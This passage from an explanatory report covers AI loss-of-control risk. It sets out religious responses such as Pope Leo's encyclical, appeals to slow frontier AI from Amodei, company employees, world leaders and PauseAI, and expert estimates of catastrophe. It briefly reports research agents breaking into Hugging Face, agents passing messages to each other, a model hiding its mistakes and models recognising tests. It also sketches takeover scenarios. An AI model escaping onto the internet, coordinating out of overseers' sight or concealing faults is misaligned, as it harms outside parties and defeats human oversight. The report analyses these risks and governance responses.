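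The demand for consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. A company can now train a more capable model unless somebody shows that it's too dangerous. Under Benanti's rule, the company would have to wait until most experts agreed that it was safe. They may never agree, because nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and experts already disagree about what tests on weaker models prove. Readers who consider the risk tiny will therefore see the rule as a permanent ban, though those who consider the risk large may accept such a ban if nobody ever finds a safe method.

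Public consent is also hard to arrange. An election in the United States gives American voters some say over American companies, but an agent that escaped from one of those companies could do damage in Kenya. A world referendum isn't going to happen. Treaties that elected governments debate and ratify would be more realistic, but they would leave out everyone who lives under an unelected government.

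Some evangelical Protestants focus more on the fear of uncontrollable machines. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent an open letter to President Trump. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. The National Association of Evangelicals has since published its own policy statement.

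Moore and Rodriguez's distinction is hard to apply to some systems, though it is attractive because it keeps the benefits and drops the main danger. It would be easier to apply to a program that only reads X-rays than to a laboratory agent that designs drugs, orders chemicals, runs experiments overnight and changes its plan according to the results. Such an agent is both a tool for curing disease and an autonomous system whose expertise may soon exceed its supervisors'. Classifying it requires finding out what it can do and whether anyone can stop it, which is the same technical work that religious leaders are asking governments to demand.

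### Treating software as a god

The Bible repeatedly mocks people who carve a statue and then pray to it. *Antiqua et Nova* applies this criticism to AI. It says AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but couldn't speak, because AI can speak, or at least seem to.

In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), a post on his religionprof blog, the New Testament scholar James McGrath writes that his big concern is that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, not that AI will "become sentient and rebel".

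McGrath is right to doubt the film version, but the argument about loss of control doesn't depend on AI being sentient or rebelling. The two worries can also reinforce each other, since people who regard a system as wiser than themselves will be slow to switch it off. A much milder form of this happened at Daniel's company, where, after six months without trouble, people relaxed the rules that limited the payment agent.

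Nearly everyone can agree that people shouldn't trust software without checking it, but a religious objection can remain even when the checks come out well. If an AI adviser gave excellent advice for twenty years, a secular critic of over-reliance would have little left to complain about. A believer could still object to a man following all its advice on how to live, on the grounds that this is idolatry even if the adviser is reliable.

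Leo's remarks in Paris fall between these positions. According to Stanciuc, he said AI systems can correlate data but can't answer questions about the meaning of life, because that meaning is "rooted in lived experience". An atheist could easily agree that a program has limited authority on grief because it has never lost a parent. But many people will still find its answer helpful, since it has processed a great deal of writing by bereaved people. The argument about lived experience doesn't show that they are wrong to find it helpful.

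Leo's favourite image for AI is the Tower of Babel. In the Book of Genesis, people with a single language try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech. Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* reports that in Paris Leo contrasted Babel with Pentecost, when people from many nations each heard the apostles in their own language. He reads Babel as a story about imposed uniformity, and so about who gets to choose, as well as about pride, the theme preachers usually find in it.

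### Who gets a say?

Leo said at the launch that he had heard "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made". He was speaking about exclusion more generally, but the description fits Hugging Face and the owner of the German wiki well, because the firms testing agents in 2026 didn't ask them whether they would accept the risk.

Leo's remedy, which he explains in paragraphs 68 to 72 of the encyclical, is an old Catholic principle called subsidiarity. It holds that higher authorities shouldn't take over what families, local groups and associations can do for themselves, and that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, so that those people have a say beforehand.

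Catholics have traditionally used the principle to protect local life from an overbearing state. Leo applies it to large technology companies, which he argues are the highest level in the digital world because they set the terms on which people find work, get access to services and communicate. He wants independent checks on these companies, transparency about their algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to appeal. He also wants schools, universities, local communities and religious bodies to have a say in the choices that affect daily life.

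Some decisions fit this approach very well. Parents and teachers can judge whether an AI tutor suits their school, and they will know things about the children that no ministry does. If the tutor works badly, they can stop using it, and the school in the next town doesn't have to repeat the mistake.

Subsidiarity is harder to apply to frontier models. A town council can't inspect a model that a company trains on another continent, and a country's own precautions help little if an agent escapes from a less careful country. But subsidiarity doesn't require every decision to be local. Leo writes that the state must intervene when necessary without permanently taking over other people's responsibilities, and he asks for more effective international institutions. In his speech to legislators, he likewise places oversight at local, national and international levels. So a reasonable reading would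 leave the tutor to the school, give inspection of frontier models to governments, and use treaties for what no single government can control.

The call to give people a say is also the part of the religious case that is easiest to separate from religion. Leo thinks people deserve a say because God made each of them in his image, but a democrat who thinks people should consent to the risks others impose on them would want much the same institutions.

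Participation has drawbacks. A company that had to consult every affected group before each update would release very few updates, even to fix security flaws. The best-organised groups may also not represent the most affected people. Religious bodies have the same problem, since a bishop who speaks for his diocese usually hasn't asked all its members for their views on hiring algorithms.

### What people owe the earth and later generations

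Many believers hold that the world belongs to God and that people have a duty to look after it. Benanti applies this duty to the electricity, water and rare minerals that AI requires, and wants the whole supply chain to be sustainable. He also asks for attention to the data workers and communities that bear the material burdens.

These are serious concerns, but they have little to do with whether anyone can stop an AI system. A data centre uses the same amount of water whether or not people can control the AI running in it. Slower AI development might ease both problems, which may be why religious writers often mention them together.

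The duty to later generations matters more for control. Leo writes in paragraph 76 that decisions about AI must consider the effect on all peoples and on those not yet born, as well as "the immediate benefit for a few". A permanent loss of control would fall mostly on people who can't vote or buy shares today. Secular philosophers have also argued at length that these people count. Faith offers a different reason for restraint, which is that the present generation would be risking a world it never owned.

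But the duty doesn't always favour caution. A woman born in 2060 would suffer from a permanent loss of control over AI, but also if forty years of excessive caution had delayed a cure for her illness. Leo praises the ability to give up immediate benefits for the sake of future people. To apply that here, somebody still has to estimate how much harm a delay would do and how much danger it would remove.

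### How far do other religions agree?

Catholic documents make up a large share of this debate partly because the Church has a central authority that can issue them. Sunni Muslims, Hindus and most Buddhists have no comparable authority, and their leaders' best-known positions on AI come from joint declarations.

The most prominent religious statement on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short set of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in January 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders signed in July 2024 at a meeting in Hiroshima co-organised by the Japanese branch of the interfaith network Religions for Peace. Christian and Jewish leaders signed a separate statement in Rome in October 2025.

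Jews and Christians can share most of these arguments without compromise, because the Tower of Babel, the ban on idols and the belief that God made people in his image all come from the Hebrew Bible. Muslims also condemn idolatry, and many describe people as trustees of the earth. Buddhists don't believe in a creator God, so they would more naturally begin with compassion and preventing suffering.

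Such wide agreement requires leaving out detail. The Rome Call's principles include transparency, responsibility and reliability, and it's hard to imagine a company publicly opposing them. A Buddhist abbot and a software executive can both sign a call for responsible AI and still disagree about whether to delay the next model.

### Arguments among believers

Some preachers fit AI into biblical prophecy about the end of the world. The Book of Revelation describes an image of a beast that speaks and demands worship, and a mark that people need to buy or sell, so preachers can easily link these passages to a talking program that handles payments. If prophecy has already determined what will happen, there seems little point in regulating AI. The investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the Antichrist, has also attacked the Pope's position.

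Expecting the end of the world doesn't have to make people passive. "Let us not sleep as others do," Leo told the audience at the launch, quoting Saint Paul. Paul was writing to Christians who expected the day of the Lord to arrive like a thief in the night. A preacher who believes the last days are near could still want somebody to monitor the payment agent.

*The Tablet*, a British Catholic weekly, is more practical and urges action even if the risk turns out to be exaggerated. This argument is persuasive for measures that are worth having anyway. Companies benefit from knowing who is responsible for their agents and from testing the stop button, even if nobody ever loses control of a powerful AI system. The argument is much less persuasive for measures with serious drawbacks. A long halt to AI research could delay useful medicines, so anyone who proposes one needs to argue that the danger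 is real.

Believers also disagree about how close clergy should get to the companies. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes the Minerva Dialogues, in which Church officials and technology executives have met for years. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the encyclical's launch, and Pope Leo thanked him and accepted his invitation to "walk together". Olah welcomed the Church's involvement because the questions AI raises are "bigger than the AI research community", according to Dawn's *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of AI in major manifesto*.

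Critics of these meetings have reason to be suspicious, because a company can be photographed with the Pope without changing how it tests its models, and clergy who value the invitation may soften their public criticism. But Leo acknowledged at the launch that the Church has no technical answers of its own, and he could hardly have written about how poorly developers understand their systems without listening to some developers.

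The meetings would be easier to judge if a company came out of one accepting an obligation it had previously refused, such as letting outside inspectors stop a release. The Rome Call is voluntary, so Microsoft and IBM gave up very little by signing it. The binding treaties and independent enforcement that Benanti asks for would require them to give up more.

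## What have scientists, companies and governments asked for?

Benanti's two conditions for building superintelligence, scientific consensus and public consent, closely match those in a secular statement that tens of thousands of people signed in October 2025. Secular appeals have multiplied since then. Most of the people behind them want outsiders to test frontier models and want some way to slow development. They disagree about who should decide when to slow down and whether slowing down is enough.

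The most important appeals date from 2026. The first was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June essay about how AI is doing a growing share of AI development. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed the phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Just over a week later, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In November, critics of Anthropic published *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

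The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also made a broader appeal in September 2025, as did The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) in March and the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) in July.

| Appeal | Request | Addressed to | When the request lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI developers, then governments if developers refuse | After at least six months |
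| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | No condition |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Agree on international limits by the end of 2026 | Governments | No condition |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody named, though only governments could enforce it | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
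| The Elders, March 2026 | Manage AI with more urgency | Governments | No condition |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Be able to slow AI development worldwide | Developers and governments | No condition |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Publish the principles that guide models, accept liability, show restraint | Developers and governments | No condition |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Help develop the tools for slowing down | The US government | No condition |
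| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit outside evaluators, then slow down together | Frontier companies and governments | When safety work has had "adequate time" |
| *A Call for Control*, September 2026 | Test models, share incident reports, explore an international institution | Companies, governments and UN members | No condition |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | Halt training of the most powerful models by treaty | Governments | When people can build them safely and under democratic control |
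| Stuart Russell | Show that people can control a system before releasing it | Developers | For each system, once its developer has shown this |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | The public | No condition |

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose it if developers refused. No developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

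Amodei now wants to slow down but still thinks the letter made little sense. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares slowing down to work on their alignment with studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". That is a fair point about laboratory research, but people could also have used the time for work that didn't depend on the models, such as training inspectors and deciding how companies should report incidents.

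Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it but regretted doing so within days, as he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". Newspapers put "extinction" in their headlines. Schneier decided he should learn not to sign group statements.

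His mistake is easy to make, because a sentence that short leaves each signatory to fill in the details. A long list of names is good evidence that many people are worried, but weaker evidence that they share the same worry.

### Banning superintelligence or proving control

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is also very short, but it includes a specific request that nobody develop superintelligence until two conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter, introduced the statement. It soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

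The ban would not affect most current software. Daniel's company could keep its payment agent, and a hospital could keep a program that reads X-rays. But developers often don't know how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a company that expected a modest improvement could get a very large one and break the ban by accident. Governments would therefore have to set the limit earlier, perhaps at a certain amount of computing power or at AI research without human supervision, and would ban some harmless systems as a result.

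The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but predicted that turning the call into action would be difficult. A year later, the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call asked UN members only to "explore" an institution that could set standards.

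Russell has long argued that a company should have to show that people can control its system before releasing it, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe. Unlike the superintelligence statement, his proposal doesn't require the world's experts to agree about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The developer of a payment agent, for example, could show that the stop button works halfway through a transfer, during a network failure and after a software update.

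Nobody knows how to give a proof of that kind for a frontier model. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test, so a strict regulator might never approve anything. Developers would say this amounts to a ban. Someone who agrees with Russell can answer that being unable to show control over a product is a poor reason to be allowed to sell it. The dispute is then about how much evidence is enough, which regulators of medicines and aircraft also have to decide.

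### Asking for brakes before using them

Anthropic argued in June that AI systems might be able to design their own successors before most institutions were ready. According to Gizmodo, the company thought that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if that were possible. A month later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" addressed how to make a slowdown possible.

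They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately across the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that this was not a call for a stop or a pause.

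Some company leaders signed too. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* found chief executives and chief scientists among the first signatories. The software developer Simon Willison, who later counted 1,324 names, noted that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some may be, but signing is easy, and the request is mild enough for someone who is only slightly worried.

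Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that AI companies need help to slow down because any company that did so alone would lose out to its competitors. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion if both spent six months testing their next model, and $8 billion if both rushed. If only one rushes, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Each company therefore earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. If the other tests, it earns $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and if the other rushes, it earns $8 billion instead of $3 billion. So both rush, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested.

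A promise to wait doesn't solve this, because each company would fear that the other was secretly training. They need a way to check, which might mean inspectors inside the companies or meters that show how hard a data centre is working, along with an agreed penalty for cheating.

Governments can already delay or suspend the release of some AI models. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research and tests, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

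### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown as well as the ability to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also said the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a large group of equally misaligned but more capable agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

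He published no calculation for that forecast. The July break-in lasted less than three days, and a swarm would have to keep beating defenders to hold on to millions of computers. His more general argument is that if models are becoming more capable faster than their developers can correct their aims, the same fault will do more damage each time, and that doesn't depend on the date.

His plan has three steps:

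1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

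Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares it with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

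Other executives replied warmly and, for the most part, briefly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding back abilities would be a much smaller concession, because Amodei's first worry is about what AI does inside the companies.

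The third step had the worst reception. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei had made that accusation easy by also supporting restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He wants China to agree to a slower race while the United States keeps its lead. China might still accept if it feared losing control of its own agents, but it would have to trust a plan designed by an American competitor.

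In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, give evaluators access and keep to "speed limits" that prevent fully recursive self-improvement. The law would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

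### What 22 leaders asked for

The Finnish and Norwegian call came from people who bear the risk of AI but don't control the technology. Its 22 signatories on the first day included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies build most frontier models.

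The leaders want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Mandatory testing would require a law, because a company can't impose it on its competitors. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, so that poorer countries don't have to rely on an American company's own claims about what its model can do.

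The proposed institution would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders didn't specify how capable a model would have to be to trigger a meeting, or what governments could decide there.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency also started with limited powers. Governments founded it in 1957, and it gained the right to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries only after a treaty came into force in 1970. The precedent is encouraging for people who think a weak institution is worth having, but 13 years is a long wait for anyone who shares Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed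 the call and encouraged experts from frontier companies to work with the UN's scientific panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### Campaigners who reject the companies' approach

PauseAI's members think pacing would slow companies down without changing where they end up. Suppose evaluators find that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes. Under Amodei's plan, the company would take some extra months to correct the fault, then train a stronger model. PauseAI wants no company to train that stronger model until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A company that finds one hidden fault may have missed others, so PauseAI has a reasonable argument against relying on each repair. But a treaty would have to include governments that have refused even to slow down.

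PauseAI's leaders signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. So did Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Thomas Dietterich, who in 2015 had judged the risk of losing control very small and far off, also signed. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November.

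People who disagree on most other issues could sign the statement because it criticizes Anthropic without proposing any policy. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it and using its reputation for safety to gain power.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. In its filing for investors, the company described Claude's help in building the next Claude as a "virtuous cycle" that could give it a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that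 the physicist Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of being "pedal to the metal" in private, and that the company didn't immediately respond.

The conclusion that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" is harder to assess. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter isn't a technical test of the company's models. The signatories single out Anthropic because of how it presents itself, and they don't compare its safeguards with those of its rivals.

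Amodei argues in his defence that a careful company can raise standards at other companies, since competitors copy practices that attract good staff and customers. In his November essay he admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A leading company could therefore justify almost any speed by saying that it needs to stay ahead. His promise to stop if AI can't be safe does little to prevent this while Anthropic decides whether AI is safe.

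### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics suspect that the companies' warnings are partly advertising, since saying a product might escape human control also suggests to customers that it is powerful, and partly a way to gain a say in government rules. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January as "a positioning statement". When he called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company was winning the race at the time and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

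The wording of the warnings can't settle whether they are a sales tactic. Fear is an odd way to sell software to banks and hospitals, and a company that only wanted attention could talk about curing diseases, which Amodei also does. But a nervous customer may well be attracted by a seller who says the technology is dangerous and presents himself as the careful one. Looking at what people have given up is more helpful.

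Some employees have left AI companies even though they stood to lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the danger. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. It's hard to see how either man would profit from advertising a company he was leaving. Their resignations are strong evidence that they were sincere but much weaker evidence that they were right, and employees who see little danger have no reason to resign in public.

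The companies have made some sacrifices. OpenAI delayed some of its training after the July break-in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give access to evaluators who may find embarrassing things. Anthropic is also in a legal battle with the White House, which wanted it to remove restrictions on models that the Defense Department uses. The dispute suggests that the company will sometimes risk money and political favour for a principle, though it isn't about losing control of AI. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, though that is his own account.

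The companies have refused to make the largest sacrifices. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, continued to use Claude to build its successors and, Mint reports, raised $81.3 billion from its share sale. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The prisoner's dilemma partly excuses this, because a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it also means that people shouldn't rely on a company's promise to stop, since the company will be most tempted to break it when stopping matters most.

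The suspicion about rules is easier to check, because anyone can work out whom a proposed rule would hurt. Suppose a team of embedded evaluators costs $20 million a year. A company worth over a trillion dollars could easily afford this, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank would close. If the rule covers only frontier companies, as Amodei proposes, the start-up would not have to pay. Limits on speed give more reason for suspicion, because if every company develops at half its former speed, a rival that would have caught up with the leader in one year needs two.

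Critics also have interests. Some who signed against Anthropic run or invest in businesses that compete with it or depend on freely available models, which strict rules might restrict. Both their accusations and the companies' warnings may still be correct. Russell, PauseAI and the 22 leaders, who aren't selling a frontier model, also want outside control.

The companies' motives matter more for deciding who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. That seems right even if Amodei is sincere, because his successor may not be, and shareholders now have a claim on the company.

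### Applying the appeals to one break-in

Nearly everyone behind the detailed proposals agrees that outsiders should examine frontier models and that people need to be able to slow development down. But they would have handled the Hugging Face break-in very differently from one another.

One of Amodei's embedded evaluators might have found the messages that agents were leaving each other in May and reported them. But the duties he lists are to verify, report and help assess, so OpenAI could have read the report and continued the test.

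Testing before deployment, which the 22 leaders want, would probably have missed the problem, because most of the agents used a model that OpenAI never meant to deploy. Russell's rule has the same gap if it applies only to releases. Shared incident reports might have helped more. If OpenAI had told other companies in June that its agents were getting out onto the internet, Hugging Face could have looked for exposed login details.

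The tools the employees want would have let governments slow the whole industry, but only if someone had first noticed a reason to do so. The treaty PauseAI proposes might have prevented both the research model and any useful work that came from it.

Whoever judges the evidence also needs the authority to act on it. An evaluator who can only write reports depends on the company to act on them, and a company that wants to wait may need its rivals to wait too. Amodei's November proposal would put limits into law, while PauseAI would halt development first and make developers earn permission to continue. If evaluators and developers disagreed about whether a model was ready, that would be a reason to wait under PauseAI's treaty, but work could continue under Amodei's speed limits unless somebody had the power to stop it.

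## How worried are experts and the public, and what are the numbers worth?

How strict a speed limit or a treaty should be depends partly on how large the danger is, and experts disagree widely about that. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that AI researchers in one of the field's largest surveys estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at anywhere from 0% to 100%.

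Each estimate is for a particular event over a particular period, and some apply only if developers or governments behave in a certain way. News reports often leave out one of these details, which can change what the number means.

### What have individual experts estimated?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the best-known figures. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20% (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within ten years seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). If the risk stays constant, 10% per decade comes to about 27% over thirty years, so if we take his figures literally, he had become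 more worried. But he may simply have been agreeing with a number in the news that week.

That number probably came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" in a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, which moves the end of the period from 2036 to about 2030.

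Amodei's figure is much vaguer. According to the journalist Ken Donnelly, in September 2025 he put the odds of AI turning out "really, really badly" at 25%, and gave the other 75% to its turning out "really, really well". He didn't give a date, and the two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. "Really badly" could also include a dictatorship that uses perfectly obedient AI to control its citizens, which would not be a loss of control over the software. Elon Musk has said around 20%, but he also said that he "probably" agreed with Hinton, so his estimate adds little to Hinton's.

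Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has given more careful estimates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called this an all-things-considered estimate, so it should already allow for what he expects companies and governments to do about the risk.

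Two months later he gave a much higher number in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In a takeover, as he uses the word, AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

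Christiano's coin flip applies only if developers rush, so he didn't necessarily become three times as worried between September and November. A person could give a rush a one-in-five chance, and put the risk at 50% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. The overall risk would then be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%. These inputs are invented, and the coin flip has no three-year limit, but the example shows how one person can hold both views. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin first says that the risk may be as high as 50% without significant extra precautions, but then drops the condition and urges listeners to help bring "this risk down from 50%".

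Christiano also sees about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, somebody will have built AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will try to overthrow the government.

Sceptics give fewer numbers. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that the AI researcher and author Gary Marcus doesn't see a credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, but does think AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. He can therefore support strict rules for AI and reject Hubinger's estimate without contradicting himself. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to the method, calling a 10% figure from Hinton "not grounded on science",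 according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk, but that means very low estimates aren't based on measurement either. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a sceptic can reasonably start by giving any new prediction a low probability. But people have rarely had the chance to build something that might outwit them, so it's unclear how relevant those failures are to this prediction.

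The highest figures often come from people close to the technology. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that many work on safety, and that those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. The interviews can show that serious insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are.

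### What do larger groups of experts say?

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published the results of its fourth survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

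The main question is how likely future progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly severe and permanent way. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only a tenth of those invited responded, so the results could greatly overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the share of all invited researchers who would say at least 10% would still be about 34%, compared with 51% of respondents. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers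 who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million.

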